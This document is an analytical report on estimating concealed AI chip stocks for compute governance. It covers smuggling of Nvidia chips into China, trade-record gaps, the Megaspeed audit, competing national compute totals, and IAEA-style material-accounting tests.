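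Gas generation is hard to conceal at a large site. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas power needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, so a 120-megawatt site would need roughly 160 to 200 megawatts of generators. It would also need a steady supply of gas. The IEA already uses satellites to track the construction of such projects. Ostrovsky describes an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found a sharp rise in nitrogen dioxide near the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis after the company xAI installed gas turbines. All of these signs would be much weaker at a 6-megawatt site.

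Chips might be easier to hide in a known data centre. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use only about half of the grid capacity they request, because they keep reserves for failures and maintenance. An operator with a 200-megawatt connection that normally uses 100 megawatts could use those reserves to add about 40,000 of the 1,000-watt chips without a new power line. The additional load would appear on the meter, but the operator could attribute it to ordinary servers or to heavier use of its declared chips, so inspectors would have to go inside and count the chips.

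More efficient chips are harder to find through their electricity use, just as they are through their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, while Scher and Thiergart use a factor of 1.6 a year. After five years, the computing capacity that now takes 120 megawatts would need about 22 megawatts at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. Spread over twenty sites, that is around 1 megawatt each or less, about as much as a supermarket or a hotel. Only someone who can still obtain new chips gets this advantage, because an H100 server that is already hidden will draw as much power in five years as it does today.

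## Smuggled chips: estimating a stock that its owners conceal

Smuggled chips are the best-studied part of the hidden stock. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have brought large numbers there anyway. The worldwide sales count includes most of these chips, but it doesn't show how many later entered China.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It uses evidence of diversion (chips that left legal supply chains outside China) and of resale (chips offered for sale inside China). Nearly every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so Epoch AI can estimate the same total from each. The estimate counts only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

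### Evidence of diversion

Epoch AI listed the cases that indictments and press investigations had described in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed:

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The smuggling cases that Epoch AI counts were mostly allegations that no court had ruled on when it published its estimate. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to another company, which allegedly passed most of them on to China. The prosecutors specify how much reached China only for April and May 2025, when they allege that $510 million of servers did. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers reached China. For Megaspeed,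 a cloud company in Singapore, it assumes that anywhere from zero to all 50,000 chips were smuggled.

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors argue partly that the buyer did not have the space to store or use so many servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, makes a similar point about electricity. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand, where the buyer was reportedly based, has only a few hundred megawatts in total. This is consistent with the chip count, since 80,000 chips drawing 1,000 watts each would need about 139 megawatts, including the rest of the computing equipment.

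Orders are a poor guide to how many chips arrived. According to a plea agreement described by The Wire China, the company Hao Global initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for around $160 million. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea agreement treats as having reached China, about a quarter of the order.

### How much smuggling goes undetected

To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI has to guess the detection rate, which is the share of diverted chips that has come to light. The calculation is roughly:

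smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate

Taking the middle of the ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed, about 190,000 of the 282,000 H100e reached China. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reports is 80%, which leaves about 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
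| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median detection rate is about 25%. Epoch AI gives the range for this rate as 10 to 80% in the main text but 10 to 60% in a note. The discrepancy affects only the lower end of the chip estimate.

The upper end of the estimate depends mainly on the possibility that only a tenth of smuggling has come to light. Varying the accuracy of the reports from 61 to 94% changes the total by a factor of only about 1.5.

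There is no direct evidence for the detection rate, so Epoch AI based its figure partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. Tax authorities can learn how much evasion they normally miss by auditing taxpayers at random, but nobody has audited a random sample of chip buyers.

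A single detection rate may also be misleading, because large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the alleged capacity. If investigators had found 80% of the capacity moved by large schemes but only 10% of that moved by small ones, the same evidence would imply a total of about 400,000 H100e, more than half of it from small schemes.

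### Evidence of resale

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise them. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The middle of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers and that companies arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to about 145,000 chips.

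The number of chips per seller is much less certain than the number of sellers, because the highest estimate is nearly 60 times the lowest. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Financial Times reported that one company sold almost $400 million of chips during the few months in 2025 when the United States blocked sales of the H20. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for that period, this would be nearly 10,000 chips, about the number that six typical sellers would sell in a year. A few sellers of that size could change the total a lot.

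This part of the model builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, they claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. The listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

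The figure of 100,000 unsold chips looks too high. CNAS estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in all of 2024, so the unsold chips would be more than two thirds of a year's supply. Some sellers may have advertised chips they hoped to obtain, and several may have advertised the same ones.

### Combining the two estimates

Some chips appear in both sets of evidence. Five cases are on both of Epoch AI's lists, and Supermicro servers were among the products that the Financial Times found on sale in China. Adding the two estimates would therefore count many chips twice. Epoch AI averages them instead, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities:

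| Estimate | Median (H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The lower end of the combined interval is higher than that of either estimate because the simulation draws one value from each estimate and averages them, and the two are rarely both low. This method makes sense if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent and tend to cancel. If one estimate is simply wrong, averaging makes the result look too certain. If Epoch AI had instead drawn from just one estimate, chosen at random, in each run, the lower end would have been between 180,000 and 230,000 H100e, and the upper end between 1.6 and 2.3 million.

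Epoch AI notes that averaging also raises the median. A weighted average of the two medians, with more weight on diversion, would be below 615,000. The combined median is higher because both distributions include a small chance of very large values, which pull up the averages.

Epoch AI's estimate is higher than earlier ones. In April 2025 an analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% confidence interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. About half of the difference comes from the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates 466,000, while CNAS's estimate for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025 add up to 378,000. The rest comes from the types of chip, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers brought in more of the newer, faster models. The three estimates overlap, but this is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI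 borrowed much of CNAS's resale method.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggling rose from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records

Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares Chinese and Malaysian records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

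Smuggling could produce such a gap, because an exporter of restricted chips has a reason to keep them out of Malaysia's records, while the Chinese importer has less reason to hide them. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a shipment falsely declared as electrical components. If it had got through, it would not have appeared as servers in Malaysia's export figures.

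If AI servers account for the entire $3.2 billion gap, it represents 128,000 H100e at $25,000 per H100, or about 180,000 with the mix of chips in the Supermicro case, which cost about $17,700 per H100e. These figures are between a fifth and just over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Epoch AI's list of cases may already include some of these chips, so adding them to it could count some twice.

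Two countries' trade figures normally differ, however, and this gap has several possible innocent explanations. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that China records where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it sends them. If a Malaysian factory assembles servers and ships them to China through Singapore, China records an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Countries also often leave goods in transit out of their export figures. Differences in timing and the cost of freight and insurance also contribute, but they could hardly make one total six times the other.

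China's practice can also hide smuggling from this comparison. China should record a server made in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia as Taiwanese, so the server would not widen the Malaysian gap unless its paperwork listed Malaysia as the origin. The gap could therefore be larger or smaller than the value of the chips smuggled through Malaysia.

Nanos and colleagues find that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Much of this gap may be legal trade through other countries. The ratio is also a poor measure of the gap's size, since it could be large just because Taiwan sends few servers to China directly.

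The customs category is a further problem because it includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Nanos and colleagues address this by dividing the value of the trade by the number of units. For Malaysia and Indonesia, the average is $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and an AI server $400,000, an average of $350,000 would mean that AI servers made up 87% of the units and more than 99% of the value.

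This is good evidence that most of the money went on AI servers, but the price rose to this level only in 2026, so it doesn't explain the gap in 2024 and 2025. Price also doesn't show which chips are restricted and which are licensed. The United States has allowed some H200 sales to China since December 2025, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of them have entered the mainland, which would be worth about $1.2 billion at $31,000 each. Nanos and colleagues estimate that public statistics show about $11 billion or more of suspicious trade in 2026, although only part of that is recorded imports into China.

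Records of individual shipments and purchases give firmer evidence but cover far fewer chips. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the non-profit research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Kondi also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. At the universities' average price of about $30,000 per chip, the two sets of records cover about 500 chips, or about 0.1% of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate. Kondi thinks the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they include only chips that the available documents mention explicitly.

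### Megaspeed: a stock check of one buyer

A more direct method is to compare the chips a company has bought with the chips it has. Nvidia did this in late 2025 for Megaspeed, which rents out computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. That left about 50,000 chips, or 37%, unaccounted for.

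The average import price was about $34,000 per chip, so the 50,000 chips were worth around $1.7 billion. Their computing capacity would be 50,000 H100e if they were all H100s and about 125,000 H100e if they were all B200s. Epoch AI assumes that 80% were B200s, which gives 111,000 H100e.

An audit of this kind can find fewer chips than a company bought even if none were smuggled. The company may have stored, returned or legally resold some of them. Epoch AI estimates that 20 to 40% of the capacity sold worldwide was not yet running at the end of 2025, so a survey limited to working data centres could miss 37% of an ordinary buyer's chips. Installation delays are a weaker explanation for Megaspeed if most of its chips arrived before June 2025, when Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, because Megaspeed would then have had months to install them.

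Nvidia now disputes that the chips are missing. Grunewald reports that the company visited more Megaspeed warehouses and later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia "counted every one". But Nvidia has not published how many chips it found in the warehouses. It told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also has an interest in the result, because it sold the chips. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

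The official investigations into Megaspeed are still open. The most recent official account is the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued on 17 November. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. US agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges against Megaspeed. In Singapore, police have found no offence, but investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

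The outcome affects the estimate of all smuggling. In the rough calculation above, Megaspeed accounts for about 55,000 H100e before the adjustments for accuracy and detection. At a 25% detection rate, the total would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's chips went to China, and rise to about 790,000 if all 50,000 did.

A larger allegation appeared after Epoch AI published its estimate. Grunewald cites a report by The Information, based on accounts from two people, that Chinese companies had moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. It is unclear how many of these chips Megaspeed had bought. Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips is about 300,000 more than the known cases contained, so a scheme of this size could still fit within it. But if the allegation is true and these chips were not already counted in the known cases,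 this one scheme would account for most of the 300,000, and the real total could easily be higher than the median.

Few governments could repeat Nvidia's check. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister asked the United States for the names of companies importing Nvidia's advanced chips, because the Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of the customers. Without a list of imports, inspectors who count the chips in a building can't tell whether any are missing.

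The US export rule of November 2026 could improve the records. Exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also require licences, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but exporters have to report them. Most legal shipments to those countries should therefore leave a record with the US government, although this won't help trace chips that arrived earlier.

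### SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts

SemiAnalysis gives a larger figure than Epoch AI, but measures it in power rather than number of chips. Nanos and colleagues repeat the firm's finding that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. That conversion is correct only if the figure covers the chips alone, at 1,000 watts each. If it also includes the rest of the servers and the networking equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would power only about 860,000 such chips.

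The conversion to H100e is even less certain, because it also depends on the age of the chips:

| What the 1.5 gigawatts includes | Chips assumed | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Whole data centres, with cooling | World average at the end of 2025 | 1.0 million |
| All computing equipment | Same mix as Colossus 2 | 1.8 million |
| Chips alone | World average at the end of 2025 | 2.5 million |
| Chips alone | All B200s | 3.8 million |

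SemiAnalysis also published its figure later, in November 2026, while Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e runs only to the end of 2025. If smuggling had continued at its 2025 rate, Epoch AI's total would have reached about 1.1 million H100e by mid-November 2026. The two estimates therefore agree fairly well if SemiAnalysis's figure is for the power of whole data centres, but if it is for the power of the chips alone, it is more than twice Epoch AI's extended total.

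SemiAnalysis reserves much of its data for paying subscribers, so outsiders can't check the calculation. Nanos and colleagues do describe one comparison behind their view, which finds that the countries that make and assemble the hardware ship significantly more GPUs than data centres outside China report having. This gap is the difference between two totals, so it is sensitive to small errors in either. All the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need roughly 30 gigawatts, and a 5% error in that figure would amount to 1.5 gigawatts. Chips in warehouses or awaiting installation could account for more than that. SemiAnalysis also uses private sources, which may provide stronger evidence than the subtraction alone.

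### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Published AI models offer another kind of evidence. Developers usually start training by setting a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to random values. Computers generate these values from a number called a seed, and on a GPU the results can also depend on the chip's design. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models*, published in November 2026, looked for traces of the starting values in the finished weights, then searched for the seed and type of chip that would reproduce those starting values.

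Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so chance alone should produce matches up to about 8 standard deviations above random variation. The strongest evidence for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed the hardware.

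The match identifies the chips that generated the starting values. The developer probably used the same chips for the rest of the training. Unemployment Labs found only one other possible explanation for the match, specially configured AMD chips, which are also restricted. It ruled this out for one of the DeepSeek models and considers it very unlikely for the other five.

The weights don't show where the chips were or how the developer got access to them. A Chinese company could have trained its model on rented chips in Malaysia without smuggling anything. Chinese financing documents described by Grunewald are separate evidence that Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, though the company disputes the documents.

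The weights also don't reveal how many chips a company has. Unemployment Labs instead estimated how many each training run would have needed, from the size of the model and the amount of training data:

computation = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are pieces of text, and active parameters are the weights the model uses for each one. Dividing the computation by 35% of a Blackwell chip's maximum speed gives the total chip time. Dividing that by the length of the run, usually two to three months, gives the number of chips. For DeepSeek-V3, an older model, the same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed using 2,048.

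The best estimates for five of the newer models range from about 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips each and total 6,600 to 9,250 chips, or about 17,000 to 23,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip. Even the upper limits add up to only 27,000 chips, or 68,000 H100e, about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. These figures cover only the final training runs. The companies could have many more Blackwell chips for experiments and serving users, or could have used the same chips for several models.

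## China's total: adding up and cross-checking a national stock

Besides smuggled chips, Chinese companies use foreign chips they buy legally, chips designed in China and chips they rent in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or a little more than 1 million H100e, but this leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Other totals for the same date are much higher, and the Chinese government publishes its own total.

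### Two estimates of 2.8 million

In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates on consecutive days. For the first, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the chips from each source:

| Source | Median (H100e) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
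| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria took the figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei from Epoch AI. The count also covers at least nine smaller Chinese designers, led by Alibaba's T-Head with 470,000 chips. These smaller designers had sold about 1.2 million chips in total, but most of the chips are weak, so they add only about 200,000 H100e.

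The low and high ends of the total range match the sums of the low and high ends above them. The true total could be near 4.8 million only if all four estimates were far too low. If their errors are independent, a narrower range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million would be enough.

For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino worked backwards from the AI work that Chinese companies do:

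minimum stock = chips busy serving users ÷ 55% + chips for training

total stock = minimum stock ÷ 20%

Corvino estimated that serving users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Business customers are the largest item, at 50,000 H100e. For that figure, Corvino started from OpenAI's disclosures about its largest customers, guessed the rest of the US market and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% as large. Corvino attributed a further 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial uses, but trusts this number least.

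For training, Corvino started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model. Allowing for underreporting, failed experiments and other developers raised this to 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run four months a year at 80% utilisation, each provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 H100e for training. Adding the 431,000 for serving users gives a minimum stock of about 558,000 H100e, and dividing that by 20% gives 2.8 million H100e.

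The last step multiplies the result by five, based on a 20% figure that comes from conversations and other people's guesses. The total would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

Corvino also seems to count idle time twice. The 20% is supposed to be the share of all chips ever bought that are working at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips. On average, only about 271,000 H100e would be working, with 237,000 serving users and 34,000 training models. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of Corvino's total.

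Official data on how much Chinese companies use AI don't settle the question, because the number of chips they imply depends on how many tokens each chip is assumed to process. TechNode (2026) reports that China's token usage passed 140 trillion a day in March 2026. Corvino assumes that an H100 processes 800,000 tokens an hour for business customers. At that rate, the official volume would need 7.3 million H100e, as a reader pointed out in a comment on ChinaTalk. But Corvino also estimates that 300 million casual users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, need about 1,000 H100e. That implies 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100e, a rate at which the official volume would need about 470,000 H100e.

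The official utilisation rate is no more helpful. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide. Replacing Corvino's 20% with this rate would cut the total to about 780,000 H100e, which is less than Zakaria's figure for Chinese-designed chips alone. The official rate probably measures something different, such as the share of capacity that operators have rented out.

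### What the agreement proves

Zakaria and Corvino used almost entirely different inputs and compared their results only after finishing. Their estimates are independent in the sense that if Zakaria had overestimated smuggling by half a million H100e, Corvino's calculation would not repeat the mistake.

However, this is a weak check, because Corvino's plausible range of 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e would also have been consistent with a supply count twice as high as Zakaria's. The assumed 20% may not be fully independent of the supply count either, because anyone who judges how busy China's chips are needs some idea of how many there are. Corvino accepts that both estimates may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel, and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* nevertheless gives the result as a narrower "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million".

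Zakaria's estimate is also close to the total implied by Epoch AI's work. Zakaria's total, excluding rented chips, is 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, which it describes as roughly a third of China's total, implying a total of about 2 million. This agreement provides little independent confirmation, because both totals use Epoch AI's data on Nvidia and Huawei. If Epoch AI had overestimated Huawei's sales by 20%, both totals would be too high by more than 100,000 H100e.

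### CSIS's 4.6 million chips

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas used SemiAnalysis data to project that China would have about 4.6 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or rented ones. These are physical chips, many of them much weaker than an H100. Zakaria's figures give an average H100e for each group:

| Chips | Harithas's projection | Epoch AI's count, as used by Zakaria | H100e per chip | Projection in H100e |
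|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 790,000 | 240,000 | 0.65 | 510,000 |
| H20 and B20 | 1.9 million | 1.5 million | 0.15 | 280,000 |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.9 million | 1.25 million | 0.56 | 1.07 million |
| Total | 4.6 million | 3.0 million | – | 1.9 million |

The projection therefore comes to about 1.9 million H100e, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million without rented chips. The two also agree on the number of physical chips, since Zakaria's estimate for China itself comes to about 4.8 million. The agreement is partly luck, because Harithas expected far more chips of the types in the table than Epoch AI counted, but left out smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese designers.

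A total in H100e depends on which measure of performance is used to convert the chips. Zakaria notes that the H20, despite its low arithmetic speed, is arguably better than an H100 at serving users because of its fast memory. Counting each H20 as one H100 for that purpose would raise China's total by almost 1.3 million. The number format also affects the conversion. IFP estimated that, without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing capacity produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether Blackwell chips get credit for their faster 4-bit mode.

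### The official figure

At a press conference in April 2026, officials said China had 1,882 exaflops of "intelligent computing" capacity at the end of March. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The transcript in China Electronics News' *电子信息制造业新产品、新模式、新场景不断涌现* (2026) specifies 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs 989 trillion such operations per second, so it takes about 1,000 H100s to provide one exaflop.

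Officials have given figures for other dates as well. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) has one for June 2025, CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) has the one for December, and the latest is from Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*:

| End of | Exaflops | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
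| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The December 2025 figure is about 10% below Zakaria's figure of 1.8 million chips in China. The March figure is slightly above it, so a three-month difference in date matters as much as the remaining disagreement.

The conversion could still be wrong by a factor of two because officials don't specify which chip speed they use. Some chips run twice as fast when half the numbers they process are zeros, and manufacturers often advertise this "sparse" speed. If officials use it too, China had only about 800,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with known sales.

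Harithas's comparison with the United States shows how far such choices can distort a result. Harithas counts each H100 as 4 petaflops, its sparse 8-bit speed, and concludes that the leading US laboratories had about 30 times China's 2025 target of 300 exaflops. At the dense 16-bit speed, the same chips would have about seven times the target. The target was also a poor guide to China's AI capacity because it covers all kinds of computing, with AI making up only 35%, according to the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* from China's industry ministry (MIIT).

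The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) makes a more extreme comparison, between the 1,882 exaflops and China's supercomputers on the Top500 list. The factor of 6,000 is not evidence of a hidden stock, because the list measures 64-bit arithmetic, which is much slower, and includes only machines that their owners submit.

The government doesn't explain how it calculates its total, but a notice from Shanghai describes how officials collected data for a national survey in 2025. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济和信息化委员会关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025) told operators to report their computing capacity, their number of chips and the share made in China. It covered working, unfinished and planned sites, and it forbade companies to disclose the data. Outsiders therefore can't check the answers or tell whether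 operators included smuggled chips. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so operators may have little reason to hide them from their own government. Officials also get some information directly through a national monitoring platform, which had connected 1,370 of the 1,882 exaflops, according to CGTN (2026).

Supply estimates offer a rough check on the growth in the official total, which rose by about 1 million H100e between December 2025 and September 2026. Over those nine months, Huawei would produce 660,000 at the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, and smuggling at the estimated 2025 rate would add 360,000. IFP's much lower estimate for Huawei would reduce the sum to about 480,000 to 660,000. The official figures therefore fit Epoch AI's estimate better, unless smuggling has increased a lot or operators have begun to report chips they already had. The doubling of the official total in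 the second half of 2025 is harder to explain, because it would have required about four fifths of all the chips that Huawei shipped and smugglers brought in during the whole year. Earlier reports were therefore probably incomplete.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Remote access, or renting chips in another country over the internet, accounts for more than a third of Zakaria's total. Grunewald notes that it is generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. The US House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control such rentals, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes opposition from industry and foreign governments.

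Zakaria estimated the number of rented chips from reports of individual projects, including a large ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia, and then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. Zakaria also asked the four largest US cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, but none would answer. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set lower and upper limits instead. The lower limit is the known rentals, about 670,000 H100e, and the upper limit is King's estimate of all the capacity available to rent on the world market, about 9 million. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower limit, if the reports are accurate. The US government may not know much more. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, a US agency was still mapping these rentals in August 2026.

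In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. Zakaria's medians give a similar share, 52%. But the share would be 37% if smuggled and rented chips were both at the low ends of Zakaria's ranges, and 70% if both were at the high ends.

Rented chips belong in China's total if the total is meant to show what Chinese developers can build. Zakaria doubts that rented chips are useful for large training runs, because sending data over long distances takes time. A reader objected that this delay is not a real barrier and that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right about the delay, since chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same data centre.

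In a world count, adding chips rented abroad to China's total would count them twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* avoids this by assigning them to the cloud company that owns them. An international agreement would also have reason to list them under the country where they are located, because that country's government can inspect the data centre or order it to cut off a customer.

The Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong pose a similar problem. The 600,000 H200s that Crawford mentions would add a third to Zakaria's total for chips in China, but Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland.

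### How far to trust the total

An estimate of 1.6 to 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025 has reasonable support. Adding up Zakaria's ranges without rented chips gives a wider range of about 1.2 to 3 million. The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable part. The official total could in principle settle the question, but the government that issued it keeps the underlying data secret.

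This is precise enough to show that China had far less computing capacity than the United States, but not to enforce a limit on China's total. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed capping China's AI computing capacity at 10% of that of the United States. The five largest US cloud and internet companies alone owned more than 14 million H100e, so the cap would have been at least 1.4 million H100e. China was below that level by Epoch AI's count of legally acquired chips. Adding smuggled chips probably put it above the cap, and adding rented chips brought it to about twice the cap. Moolenaar's later bill avoids the problem by limiting the performance of each exported chip to 110% of that of the best chip China can make at scale.

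## Nuclear material: how inspectors test whether something is missing

The estimates of China's chips differ by hundreds of thousands of H100e, and there is no agreed rule for deciding when such a gap means that chips are missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons, has for decades used a formal statistical test to decide when a gap means that nuclear material is missing.

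### Material unaccounted for

The test starts with a simple sum, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines for a plant, or part of one, between two stocktakes:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount the plant should hold according to its records. The closing stock is the amount the operator measures. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg, ships 7,400 kg and measures 370 kg at the end. It should have 400 kg, so 30 kg is unaccounted for. The result can also be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained material.

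If a site handles only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and any other number points to a mistake or a missing item. At plants that process liquids, powders or gases, the result is rarely zero because every measurement of volume or concentration has some error and material sticks to the equipment. The glossary gives an expected standard error of 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant (which extracts it from used reactor fuel) and 25% for a waste store. One per cent of 7,500 kg is 75 kg, so the missing 30 kg in the example could easily be measurement error.

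### The smallest loss the test can reliably detect

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error σ and nothing is missing, the measured result will exceed 1.645σ only 5% of the time. Inspectors who accept a 5% chance of a false alarm therefore investigate any result above that level.

A real loss shifts the whole distribution upwards by the size of the loss. If the loss is exactly 1.645σ, half of the possible results are above the alarm level and half are below it, so the inspectors have only a 50% chance of noticing. To have a 95% chance, the loss must be another 1.645σ larger:

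smallest reliably detectable loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

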